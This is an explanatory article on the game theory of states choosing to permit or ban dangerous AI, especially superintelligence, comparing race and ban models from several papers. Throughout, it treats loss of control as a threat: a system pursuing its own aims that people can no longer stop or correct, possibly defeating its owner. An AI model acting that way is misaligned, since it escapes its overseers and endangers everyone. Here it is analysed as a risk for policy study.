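# Game Theory of State Decisions to Permit or Ban Dangerous AI Technologies

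## Permitting or banning a technology as a choice between states

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. Scholars of international relations began using it in the first decades of the cold war to analyse arms races, crises and nuclear deterrence. Researchers have since applied it to the choice a government faces when it could develop a dangerous AI technology, or let companies on its territory develop one. The government can permit the work or ban it, and its best choice may depend on what its rivals do.

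Much of the public argument about such bans relies on game theory. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work was safe and the public supported it. Critics answered that states would never comply. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two of whose seven authors hold posts at the institute, summarises the critics' reasoning: even if all states would be better off stopping together, each gains by carrying on, so each will carry on. This reasoning is correct if states rank the possible outcomes in one particular way, but wrong under several other rankings.

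### The table and its vocabulary

Two states, A and B, each choose once whether to permit or ban development of a hazardous technology, without knowing the other's choice. Four outcomes are possible: both ban, only A permits, only B permits, or both permit. A *payoff* is a number for how good a state judges an outcome to be for itself. In the table below, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 its worst, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

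| | B bans | B permits |
|---|---|---|
| **A bans** | Both ban: 3, 3 | A bans alone: 1, 4 |
| **A permits** | A permits alone: 4, 1 | Both permit: 2, 2 |

When comparing the possible outcomes of two states' choices, it is easy to overlook the one in which both abstain. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum considers three cases (Britain builds and Russia does not, Russia builds and Britain does not, both build) and concludes that the balance of advantage lies with building. It never mentions the case in which neither builds, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis. An argument about AI that allows only for "we get it first" or "they get it first" also omits the case in which neither state builds the technology.

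A state's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other state. If B bans, A gets 3 from banning and 4 from permitting. If B permits, A gets 1 from banning and 2 from permitting. Permitting is therefore A's best response in both cases. A choice that is best whatever the other state does is a *dominant strategy*, and permitting is strictly dominant for A because it always gives a higher payoff than banning.

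A choice is weakly dominant, a looser condition than strict dominance, if it is never worse than the alternative and is better in at least one case. Suppose that any development of the technology, by anyone, were certain to end in the same disaster for both states, so that each gets 1 if both ban and 0 otherwise. Banning is then weakly dominant, because A gets 1 by banning and 0 by permitting if B bans, and gets 0 either way if B permits.

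A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no state gains by changing its own choice alone. The table above has one, in which both states permit and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from a mutual ban. The disaster example has two equilibria. In one, both states ban, and in the other, both permit, because a state that bans alone gains nothing. A weakly dominant ban therefore gives a treaty less support than a strictly dominant one. Equilibria are the pairs of choices that would last if states reached them, not predictions that states will reach them. When there are several, which one states reach depends on something outside the table.

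### Five rankings, five games

The next table gives one state's payoffs in five games. The rival ranks the outcomes the same way from its own side. The last column lists the equilibria in which neither state randomises its choice.

| Game | Both ban | Permit alone | Ban alone | Both permit | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Both permit |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Both ban, or both permit |
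| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | One permits while the other bans |
| Harmony | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Both ban |
| Deadlock | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | Both permit |

The *prisoner's dilemma* is the game in the first table, and the one that critics of a superintelligence ban have in mind. Zagare and Slantchev's *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches* traces the name to a story that the Princeton mathematician A. W. Tucker made up for psychology students. Two suspects are held in separate cells, and each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Both therefore confess, and both serve longer than if they had kept silent. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* applies the same ranking to citizens who would each rather let others pay for national defence. The state solves that problem by taxing them. No higher authority can compel states in the same way, so a treaty in a prisoner's dilemma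 needs penalties or rewards large enough to make a state worse off permitting the technology while others ban it than keeping the ban.

In a *stag hunt*, no player wants to defect if the other cooperates. In Rousseau's example, hunters who surround a stag will all eat well if each stays at his post, but if one chases a rabbit, the stag escapes and the rest go hungry. Jervis applies this ranking of outcomes to disarmament. Each state most prefers that all disarm, then that it stays armed while others disarm, then an arms competition, and least of all that it is disarmed while others are armed. Mutual restraint can still fail, even though it is every state's first choice, because one state may fear that the other has misunderstood the situation or cannot control itself. Once it voices that suspicion, the other has more reason to defect too. In this situation, a treaty has to provide assurance,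 meaning enough evidence of each side's ban for the other to maintain its own.

In the game of *Chicken*, two drivers speed towards each other. The one who swerves loses face, but a collision is the worst result for both. Two states in this position would each like to develop the technology while the other holds back, but each would hold back if it were sure the other would develop it. A mutual ban is unstable because either state could do better by leaving it. The two stable outcomes are those in which one state develops the technology and the other holds back. A treaty would have to remove the advantage of developing alone, or settle which state gives way and what it receives in return.

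*Harmony* is any case in which a ban is dominant for every state. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives the example of convinced free-traders, who would open their markets whatever other countries did. A treaty among such states needs only to record what they would do anyway.

In *Deadlock*, by contrast, the states prefer mutual development to a mutual ban. No bargain over a ban can benefit both, so a treaty would first have to change at least one state's preferences.

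Oye relays political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that analysts turn too readily to the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. They should first consider deadlock when they see conflict, and harmony when they see cooperation. In the case of bans, talks may collapse because the states were caught in a dilemma or because one of them wanted the technology more than the ban. States that sign a ban may comply because the treaty restrains them or because they never wanted the technology much.

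In a game that states play once, only the order of the payoffs matters. Oye explains that a change in the size of the payoffs can alter their order and so turn one game into another, and that size also matters when the same states play repeatedly, because a state that breaks its word today may lose cooperation later. Repetition improves the prospects for restraint in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In chicken it may worsen them, since a state known never to back down can expect others to back down first.

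Repetition helps states cooperate only if one round does little to change the conditions of the next, which Oye calls "quite restrictive" in practice. Annual military budgets roughly meet this requirement, but a surprise attack does not because it changes what each side can do afterwards. A technology that gave its first owner a lasting lead would likewise be closer to a game played only once.

### Where the games come from

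Zagare and Slantchev give the economist Thomas Schelling much of the credit for applying mixed-motive games to world politics. In these games the players share some interests and conflict on others, whereas the earliest military applications of game theory had treated one side's gain as the other's loss. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) has chapters on the mutual fear of surprise attack and on disarmament. In 1971 Glenn Snyder compared two of these games in the article *"Prisoner's Dilemma" and "Chicken" Models in International Politics*.

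These models influenced policy less than many people suppose. In *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, O'Neill (1990) found hardly any cases in which cold-war strategists had derived their doctrines from game theory. Most of the substantial models appeared in the later 1960s, after the doctrines had taken shape. The chicken table came from peace activists, not strategists. The philosopher Bertrand Russell compared the arms race to the teenage dare in 1957, and Anatol Rapoport wrote it down as a two-by-two game in 1965. The cold war therefore offers little precedent for governments deciding what to do about a dangerous technology by solving a game, and the games are more useful for checking an argument than for describing how officials think.

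Jervis explained why states that want only safety may still end up with neither showing restraint. He called the problem the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended. Applied to a ban, his analysis implies that mutual restraint is more likely if both states benefit more from keeping the ban, a state loses less by keeping it alone, a state gains less by permitting the technology alone, mutual development does more harm, or each state comes to expect that the other will comply.

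Jervis gives most weight to how much a state is harmed if it shows restraint and its rival does not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of moving first out of fear. His example is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union drew ahead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead made catastrophe nearly certain. The two camps in effect assigned very different payoffs to the "ban alone" cell of the table.

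### What a shared accident changes

An ordinary weapon mainly threatens the states that do not have it. With a hazardous AI technology, the developer may also have an accident that harms everyone, while only one side gets the benefit of being first. Who an accident would harm therefore matters as much to the choice between permitting and banning the technology as how severe the accident would be.

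For example, if a mutual ban gives each state a payoff of 0, an ordinary weapon might give 2 to a state that develops it alone, −3 to a state that bans it alone, and −1 to each state if both develop it. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. The risk of an accident then adds an expected loss of 3, which is the accident's probability multiplied by its damage.

| Technology | Both ban | Permit alone | Ban alone | Both permit | Game |
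|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 0 | 2 | −3 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Accident costs each developer 3 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −4 | Harmony |
| Any development costs both states 3 | 0 | −1 | −6 | −4 | Stag hunt |

If the accident hurts only the state that develops the technology, banning becomes the dominant strategy, because avoiding the accident is worth more than keeping up with the rival. If the accident hurts both states, a state that bans alone still faces the danger and also falls behind. Each state therefore prefers to develop if its rival develops, and to ban only if its rival also bans. (The last row assumes that the danger is the same whether one state or both develop the technology.) If the shared harm were 1 instead of 3, the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma, so which game describes AI depends on how likely and how damaging states believe the accident to be.

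Superintelligence is the application for which this matters most. The feared accident is loss of control, in which the system pursues its own aims and people can no longer stop or correct it. Roussel and colleagues call this a "public cost" because it threatens both the developer and the rival, and they let it exceed the whole value of winning the race because it might include human extinction. They contrast it with nuclear weapons, though the contrast holds better for building such weapons than for using them, since a nuclear war could ruin both sides too. A state weighs the public cost against the *winner's advantage*, which is how much better it is for the state to get the technology first than to see a rival get it first. This advantage is large if the winner could dominate the loser and small if the benefits, such as new medicines, spread to everyone. Nobody has built a superintelligence,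 and Roussel and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition of it, so every payoff in its table is a matter of judgement.

Autonomous weapons, the other main application, select and attack targets without further human decision. The hazards of removing that decision are narrower. A faulty weapon may kill civilians or its owner's own troops, or it may strike a rival's forces and start fighting that neither government ordered, which would harm both states. But one malfunction has a limited reach, and a state that stays out of a conflict mostly avoids the danger, while an army without the weapons may face an enemy that has them. The payoff table for autonomous weapons is therefore closer to that of the ordinary arms race. The case for a ban has to rest more on escalation and harm to civilians, which affect the payoffs only as far as governments care about them.

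### The state as a single player

All these tables treat a state as one player with one ranking of outcomes. This simplification matters for a ban, first because firms do much of the development and may rank the outcomes differently from their government. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a ban would hand the advantage to China, and cited Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, who had announced a path to superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. This equates a firm's plan with a state's move. China's government may or may not rank the four outcomes as Wu does. If it does not, a ban would require it to stop him, and the tables do not include that burden.

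Elections shorten a state's planning horizon. Roussel and colleagues model states as unitary actors, but they point to the four-year cycle of American presidential elections as a complication. A ruling party plays its own game to stay in office, and its winning strategy may contradict the country's long-term interest. Jervis adds that leaders cannot bind their successors. A state may trust its rival's present government completely and still doubt that a ban will last, because the next government may rank the outcomes differently.

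Factions inside a government make conditional policies hard to carry out. Oye observes that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon, even in response to a rival's restraint, and that leaders may find it easier to win domestic support for a fixed policy than for one that changes with what others do. This problem is most serious in the stag hunt, where the sensible policy is to ban while the other side bans and to resume if it resumes.

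None of this is a defect of game theory itself. O'Neill points out that the modeller decides who the players are, and he cites Christopher Achen's work on the conditions under which a state influenced by competing domestic groups still behaves as if it had a single set of preferences. When those conditions don't hold, a model can treat the groups themselves as players. Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator did this for the cold-war arms race, splitting each superpower into three players: its government, its voters and its military-industrial complex. The two complexes could not collude directly, but they knew how to coordinate to further their common goals.

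## When a ban is the dominant strategy in one-shot models

The most common argument against a superintelligence ban is that a state does better by developing the technology whatever its rivals do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024, writing that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world would be at stake in the race (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). James Pethokoukis warned in an October 2025 piece for the American Enterprise Institute that a moratorium would benefit China. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, gave the same warning in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. It added that an American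 ban would not eliminate the underlying risks (ITIF, 2026).

In the argument for racing, a state that develops the technology gains supremacy if its rival holds back. If the rival goes ahead, a state that holds back ends up in the rival's power and still faces the danger. A ban is dominant only if the added danger of developing the technology outweighs the gain whatever the rival does, and permitting is dominant only if the reverse is true. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven on Roussel and colleagues' model, points out that the argument for racing rests on a usually unstated assumption that the harm from losing control of the technology would be smaller than the benefit of supremacy.

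### Two conditions for a dominant ban

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes the four outcomes as formulas that make this assumption easy to test. *Y* is the value a state places on surviving, apart from any control over others. *Z* is the additional value of controlling the technology and the strategic position it brings. A state that develops alone gets all of *Z*, and a state that bans alone gets none. If both ban or both develop, each gets a share χ of *Z*. Development costs *c*, and waiting costs *d*. The chance of catastrophe is p0 if neither state develops the technology, p1 if one does and p2 if both do. A catastrophe destroys both *Y* and *Z*.

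| Outcome | Payoff to the state |
|---|---|
| Both ban | (1 − p0)(Y + χZ) − d |
| Permit alone | (1 − p1)(Y + Z) − c |
| Ban alone | (1 − p1)Y − d |
| Both permit | (1 − p2)(Y + χZ) − c |

Gan assumes that these payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma and asks how much monitoring a ban would then need. But the same formulas also show when the game is something else. Suppose first that the rival bans. Comparing the first two rows, a ban is better if

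(p1 − p0)Y + (c − d) > [(1 − p1) − χ(1 − p0)]Z

The left side is the survival value that the state protects by not starting the only project, plus the money it saves. The right side is the extra control it could expect from developing alone. Now suppose that the rival permits. Comparing the last two rows, a ban is better if

(p2 − p1)Y + (c − d) > (1 − p2)χZ

If the other state permits, a state that bans protects survival value by not adding a second project, but gives up the share of control it would have had in a race that both states survived. A ban is strictly dominant for a state when both conditions hold, and permitting is dominant when neither does.

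However, a state that meets the second condition cannot easily threaten to resume its own work if it catches a rival developing in secret. Gan derives the reverse of this inequality as the condition under which the state would resume. If resuming would make the state worse off, the rival has little reason to believe the threat. In Gan's simulated scenario, a race that starts at once has an 80% probability of ending in catastrophe. With Gan's other values (*Z* = 4, χ = 0.5, *c* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.2), the control that a state could recover is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.4, less than the 0.6 it saves by waiting. The leader would therefore prefer to wait until about six months of safety research had made a race less deadly. Very high danger thus strengthens a ban that each state wants anyway, but it can weaken a ban that depends on the threat of resuming.

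### A worked example

The next calculation, which is not in Gan's paper, uses his formulas and keeps his illustrative values of *Z* = 4, χ = 0.5, *c* = 0.8, *d* = 0.2, p0 = 0.1 and p2 = 0.4. It varies the value of survival and the danger from a single developer.

| | p1 = 0.20 | p1 = 0.25 | p1 = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk the first developer adds | 10 points | 15 points | 25 points |
| Risk the second developer adds | 20 points | 15 points | 5 points |
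| Prisoner's dilemma | Y below 3 | Y below 4 | Y below 0.8 |
| Game in the middle range | Chicken, Y from 3 to 8 | None | Stag hunt, Y from 0.8 to 12 |
| Ban dominant | Y above 8 | Y above 4 | Y above 12 |

Gan's baseline, with *Y* = 1, is in the first column. The state in this baseline values its survival, apart from control, a quarter as much as control, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If a state valued survival more than twice as much as control, a ban would be dominant at the same risks. Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of *Y* and *Z*, so the prisoner's dilemma is an assumption of his paper rather than a finding.

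In the middle range, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. When *Y* = 5, the last column is a stag hunt, so evidence that the rival is complying with a ban strengthens the case for banning. The state gets 6.1 if both ban, 5.05 if it permits alone, 3.4 if both permit and 3.05 if it bans alone. Banning gains it 1.05 if the rival bans and loses it 0.35 if the rival permits, so it should ban if it thinks the probability that the rival will ban is above 25%. For the same state, the first column is a game of chicken, and evidence of compliance weakens the case for banning. Banning there gains it 0.4 if the rival permits and loses it 0.3 if the rival bans, so it should ban only if it thinks the probability that the rival will ban is below about 57%.

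With equal shares of control, the game in the middle range depends only on whether the first or second developer adds more risk. It is a stag hunt if the first adds more and chicken if the second does. If they add the same risk, there is no middle range, and the game changes directly from a prisoner's dilemma to one in which a ban is the dominant strategy.

Whether the first or the second developer adds more risk depends on the technology. A single superintelligent system that escapes control could cause a catastrophe, so the first project may bring most of the danger. But if the main danger is that developers rush to beat each other, the second project adds more risk, because a lone developer can take its time. Autonomous weapons may be closer to this second case, because automated forces can provoke each other only if both sides have them.

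The result in this example also depends heavily on the cost of waiting. Gan assumes that development costs more than waiting, but some opponents of a ban would disagree. Daniel Castro, the president of ITIF, objects that a ban would give up medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families. These losses belong in *d*, the cost of waiting in Gan's formulas. If *d* rises from 0.2 to 2 in the first column, *Y* must exceed 26 rather than 8 for a ban to be dominant. When *Y* is below 2, the game becomes deadlock, and the states have nothing to negotiate.

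### A contest that a cautious state can still win

Roussel and colleagues derive a dominant ban in a different way. Their states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses between racing and pausing. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1. A catastrophe harms both states by an amount *C*, which can exceed 1. Racing has a safety level *s* of 0.85, meaning that if a racing state wins, its system escapes control with a probability of 15%. Pausing has a safety level of 1.

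The chance of winning depends on the capability gap Δ (delta) between the leader and the laggard, and on a quantity σ (sigma) that sets how closely the result follows the gap. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

This gives each state a 50% chance of winning when there is no gap. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. With σ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 4.5, so racing against an equal rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

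A state then compares its expected payoffs from racing and pausing. If the rival pauses, it should pause too if

C > [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P(lose) − 1

If the rival races, it should still pause if

C > [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P(lose) − 1

P(lose) is the state's own chance of losing when both states make the same choice. It is smaller for the leader, so each of the two formulas gives a different threshold for each state. The table lists the thresholds for several cases, calculated from the formulas in the paper's appendix.

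| State and assumptions | Cost of catastrophe above which it bans if the rival bans | Cost above which it bans even if the rival permits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader by 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Any cost | 1.4 |
| Laggard by 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Above that ratio, neither of two equal states gains by leaving a mutual ban. Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual development is also stable, so the game is a stag hunt. Above 8.9, a ban is the dominant strategy.

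Roussel and colleagues call the regions of their model "worlds". In Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever the other does. In Trust, each pauses if the other does. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, a race is the only stable outcome. The fourth world, Subversion, occurs only when the states are unequal. With a gap of 0.2 and a catastrophe cost of 2, the leader is above both of its thresholds and the laggard is below both of its thresholds, so the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader still wins 62% of the time, and the laggard's 38% chance of winning leaves a catastrophe risk of about 6%.

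The leader would keep a mutual pause even if the catastrophe cost were zero. If both states pause, it has an 88% chance of winning safely. Racing would raise its chance of winning to 97%, but 15% of those wins would fail, so its chance of a safe win would fall to about 83%. The laggard has little to lose by comparison. Because it must also prefer the ban, a mutual ban requires a catastrophe cost of 3.6, more than twice the figure for equal rivals.

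Gan's formulas give a similar result if the leader would get 60% of control in a contested race and the follower 40%. With the values in the first column of the worked example, a ban is dominant for the leader when *Y* is above 4.4, but the follower will join a mutual ban only when *Y* is above 11.6. When *Y* is 6, the leader bans and the follower develops. Both models suggest that a treaty between unequal states would have to offer more to the weaker one.

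A stable ban may still require a great deal of trust. Between equal rivals with a catastrophe cost of 2, a mutual pause gives each state 0.50, and racing alone gives 0.45. The difference is so small that a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure its rival will pause too. If the cost is 5, racing alone gives only 0.08, and 20% confidence is enough. The game becomes a stag hunt at the threshold for a stable ban, and just above that threshold a small doubt about the rival can restart the race.

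Two of the model's assumptions affect how its results should be interpreted. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that more of this uncertainty favours a pause. But the chances of winning in their formulas always add up to one, so somebody always builds it. A higher σ in the formulas means that racing has less effect on who wins, which is a different reason to pause. The 15% risk draws on surveys of experts, though the paper notes that median forecasts for human extinction are often nearer 5%. At 5%, the cost thresholds for equal rivals become 2.9 and 5.2. The threshold for a mutual ban rises because racing is safer, while the threshold for a unilateral ban falls because the model also assumes that safer racing is slower, so a state gives up less by pausing.

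The model shows that a ban can serve a state's own interest, but not that one does so today, and the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven doesn't claim otherwise. In its essay, the Chair interprets current investment and rhetoric as signs that the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing, although it argues that they see the danger as growing.

### When only the winner's system matters

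A simpler model uses only the value of victory *V*, the loss from ruin *D* and the probability of ruin *p*. If neither state builds superintelligence, each gets 0. If one state builds it, its system turns against everyone with probability *p*, and both states lose *D*. Otherwise the builder gains *V* and the other state loses *V*. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters because it can stop any later one.

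If the rival bans, a state that builds expects (1 − p)V − pD. This is worse than the 0 it gets from a mutual ban if

p > V / (V + D)

Above this probability of ruin, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The threshold is 50% if ruin is exactly as bad as victory is good, 10% if ruin is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. A state could therefore think that superintelligence would probably go well and still prefer a mutual ban.

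This condition doesn't depend on how much a state would lose by coming second. Aschenbrenner's fear of defeat can't turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a state can't lose a race against a rival that has banned the technology. But that fear does raise how confident a state must be that its rival will ban. Suppose that *V* is 1, *D* is 9 and *p* is 20%. If the loss from coming second is 1, a state should ban when it thinks the probability that its rival will ban is above 44%. If the loss is 5, the threshold rises to 71%. A country that fears defeat can therefore prefer the same treaty as its rival but insist on much stronger verification.

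A ban is almost never dominant in this model. If the rival builds, a state that also builds gets an even chance of victory and faces the same probability of ruin as it would under a ban. It therefore does better to build unless ruin is certain. Even then, a ban is only weakly dominant, as in the earlier example of a certain disaster.

### Why the models disagree about banning alone

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a ban is the dominant strategy for equal rivals if a catastrophe would be harmful enough, while in the simpler model no finite harm is enough unless catastrophe is certain. The results differ because a state that bans while its rival goes ahead leaves the race in the simpler model, but in Roussel and colleagues' model it keeps working towards superintelligence in a slower, perfectly safe way. Against an equal rival, it still wins 18% of the time. Each of those wins replaces a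 dangerous system with a safe one, so a unilateral ban reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If a catastrophe would be harmful enough, this reduction outweighs the lower chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues describe a pause as a temporary halt, but their formulas are closer to careful development. If a pausing state had no chance of beating a racing one, its pause would no longer reduce the danger. Racing would then be better by P × s × W however bad a catastrophe would be, and a ban would no longer be dominant. The finding that a state might pause alone therefore supports unilateral caution more than a unilateral prohibition. This doesn't affect a mutual ban in the same way, because its stability depends on what a state could gain by breaking it first.

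Gan's second condition generalizes this point. If a second developer adds no risk, p2 equals p1 and *Y* drops out. A state then can't protect its survival by banning alone, however much it values survival. It would ban alone only if the money it saved were worth more than its share of control. This gives some support to ITIF's remark that an American ban would leave the risks in place. But that objection applies to banning alone, since a mutual ban also removes the rival's project.

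The result also depends on whether the danger ends when the first system arrives. Suppose the loser finishes its system too, and each system independently has a probability *p* of ruining everyone. In the simpler model with *D* nine times *V*, the game again becomes a stag hunt at *p* = 10%, but a ban becomes dominant once *p* exceeds *V*/*D*, or about 11%. At a 20% risk per system, a state that joins the race raises the total risk from 20% to 36%, which outweighs the benefit of its better position.

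The two systems might not fail independently. If both states used similar methods, the same flaw could cause both to fail, and a second project would then add little risk. Researchers would need to know how correlated the failures are before they could say which version of the model is more accurate. In Gan's simulations, a full-speed race has an 80% probability of ending in catastrophe if the danger ends once the first programme finishes, and a 99% probability if both programmes continue to completion. Roussel and colleagues list continued development by the loser as an extension they have not yet modelled.

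### Whether a decisive advantage is a reason to race

Aschenbrenner and others argue for racing because they expect superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this premise and argues that it makes racing self-defeating. The paper also assumes that states are rational, well informed, and concerned above all with their own survival.

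The first danger Katzke and Futerman describe is war. A technology that could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent would threaten that rival's existence, so the rival might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. A state could race without much risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it could keep the project secret, or if the rivals thought they might win. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state would have no reason to race unaware rivals, that a project of the necessary scale would probably not stay secret, and that a close race would leave no time for safety.

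The same premise makes a loss of control more likely and more damaging. A state could gain a decisive lead over other advanced countries only if its systems improved very quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling them. A system able to defeat every army could also defeat the state that owned it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people who directed it could dominate their own country, so an American victory might end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

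In Gan's terms, an assumption that raises *Z* also raises p1 and p2, and may reduce what victory is worth to the public. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the game is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, but their printed table does not match this conclusion. Read in the usual order, it gives a state 10 for cooperating and 0 for defecting if the other cooperates, and 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting if the other defects, which would make cooperation dominant. Their text describes the table with the 2 and the 0 exchanged. Those payoffs do give a stag hunt, in which a state should cooperate if it thinks the probability that its rival will cooperate is above one in nine.

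How sure a state must be that its rival will keep a ban depends on how much the state would lose by breaking a mutual ban, compared with how much it would lose by keeping the ban while its rival broke it. Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could be far from perfect because mutual restraint is worth so much more than a mutual race, but that gap alone is not enough to support the inference. If the payoff for breaking the ban were 9.9 instead of 2 in the corrected table, mutual restraint would still be worth ten times as much as a race, but a state would need to be about 91% sure that its rival would keep the ban.

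Their own example also requires the United States to be very confident in China's restraint before it holds back. The United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it develops superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of developing it if the United States holds back. It regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction, so it develops the technology even though it cares only about survival. It would hold back only if it put the chance of Chinese development below 10%, which means being more than 90% confident in China's restraint. If racing carried a 60% chance of war, loss of control or another disaster of that size, 40% confidence would be enough. The case for weak verification therefore depends on the dangers being as large as Katzke and Futerman suggest, though they take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

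### How much winning is worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the premise. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They take two steps to revise the payoffs behind the case for racing.

| Payoffs | Both ban | Permit alone | Ban alone | Both permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
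| With the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With doubts about the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first revision makes a race worse for both states but leaves it a prisoner's dilemma. The second reduces the reward for developing alone. A state that is slightly ahead may not be able to dominate anyone, because domination could require a lead of many steps. Such a lead is hard to keep because rivals can steal a model, train their own systems on its answers, or sabotage the project. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, might produce a large enough lead, but it would also reduce the chance that any government stayed in control of the result.

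After the second revision, racing is still weakly dominant but not strictly dominant, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that it is no longer dominant. If its rival bans, a state gets 3 whether it races or bans, and if its rival races, it does better by racing. Any doubt that the rival will ban is therefore a reason to race. If developing alone were worth 2.5, the game would be a stag hunt, and a state would do better by banning only if it thought the probability of its rival banning was above two thirds.

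They may have been too cautious with their own argument, however. If the winner can't dominate the loser, banning alone is also less dangerous, yet they leave its payoff at 0. If that payoff rose above 1, a ban would become weakly dominant. Gan's formulas include both effects, because *Z* appears in both conditions. In the first column of the worked example, when *Z* falls from 4 to 2, a ban becomes dominant at a *Y* of 1 instead of 8. Few other changes to the example make as much difference, so one of the most important factual questions for a ban is whether a lead brings domination.

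Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a state that races makes its rival more likely to race. One-shot models leave this effect out. They add that extinction might be much worse than living under a rival's power, which would make mutual development worse than their tables suggest.

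But victory might also be worth more than these models usually allow. People who favour seeking it expect control of superintelligence to shape the world according to the winner's values for a very long time. For an individual leader, it might even mean a cure for ageing. If a government values victory as highly as it fears ruin, the simpler model gives a stag hunt only when the probability of ruin exceeds 50%. That threshold rises to 90% if the government values victory nine times as highly. At the other extreme, a government that seeks only security gains little from victory compared with a peace in which nobody has the technology, so it prefers a mutual ban even when the risk of ruin is small.

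Two governments can agree on every fact about a technology and still differ on whether to permit it. Suppose both put the risk of ruin at 20%, but one considers ruin nine times as bad as victory is good, and the other considers it only as bad as victory is good. The first would keep a ban if the second did. But permitting is dominant for the second, meaning it does better to permit whatever the first does, and the first then does better to permit too. Both end up developing the technology, although both would have preferred a mutual ban. To prevent this, a treaty would have to make developing alone less attractive to the second government, because reassuring it that its rival will keep the ban would not be enough.

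## How rivals trade safety for speed in race models

A government that permits a dangerous technology also decides how carefully its developers must work. In race models, each competitor chooses how safely to work or when to deploy, knowing that it may lose the lead by being cautious. Most of these models don't include a ban, because in them some competitor always finishes developing the technology. They are still relevant to bans because they show how much less cautious a state becomes under competition than it would be on its own, and a ban has to withstand that same pressure.

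### Safety as the price of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that later work has extended. Teams, which can stand for states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

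A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The enmity *e* is the loss from being beaten as a fraction of the loss from a disaster. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0.1, a disaster is ten times as bad as defeat. The parameter µ sets how much skill counts relative to risk-taking. At µ = 1, dropping all precautions gains a team as many points as the gap between the most and least capable possible teams.

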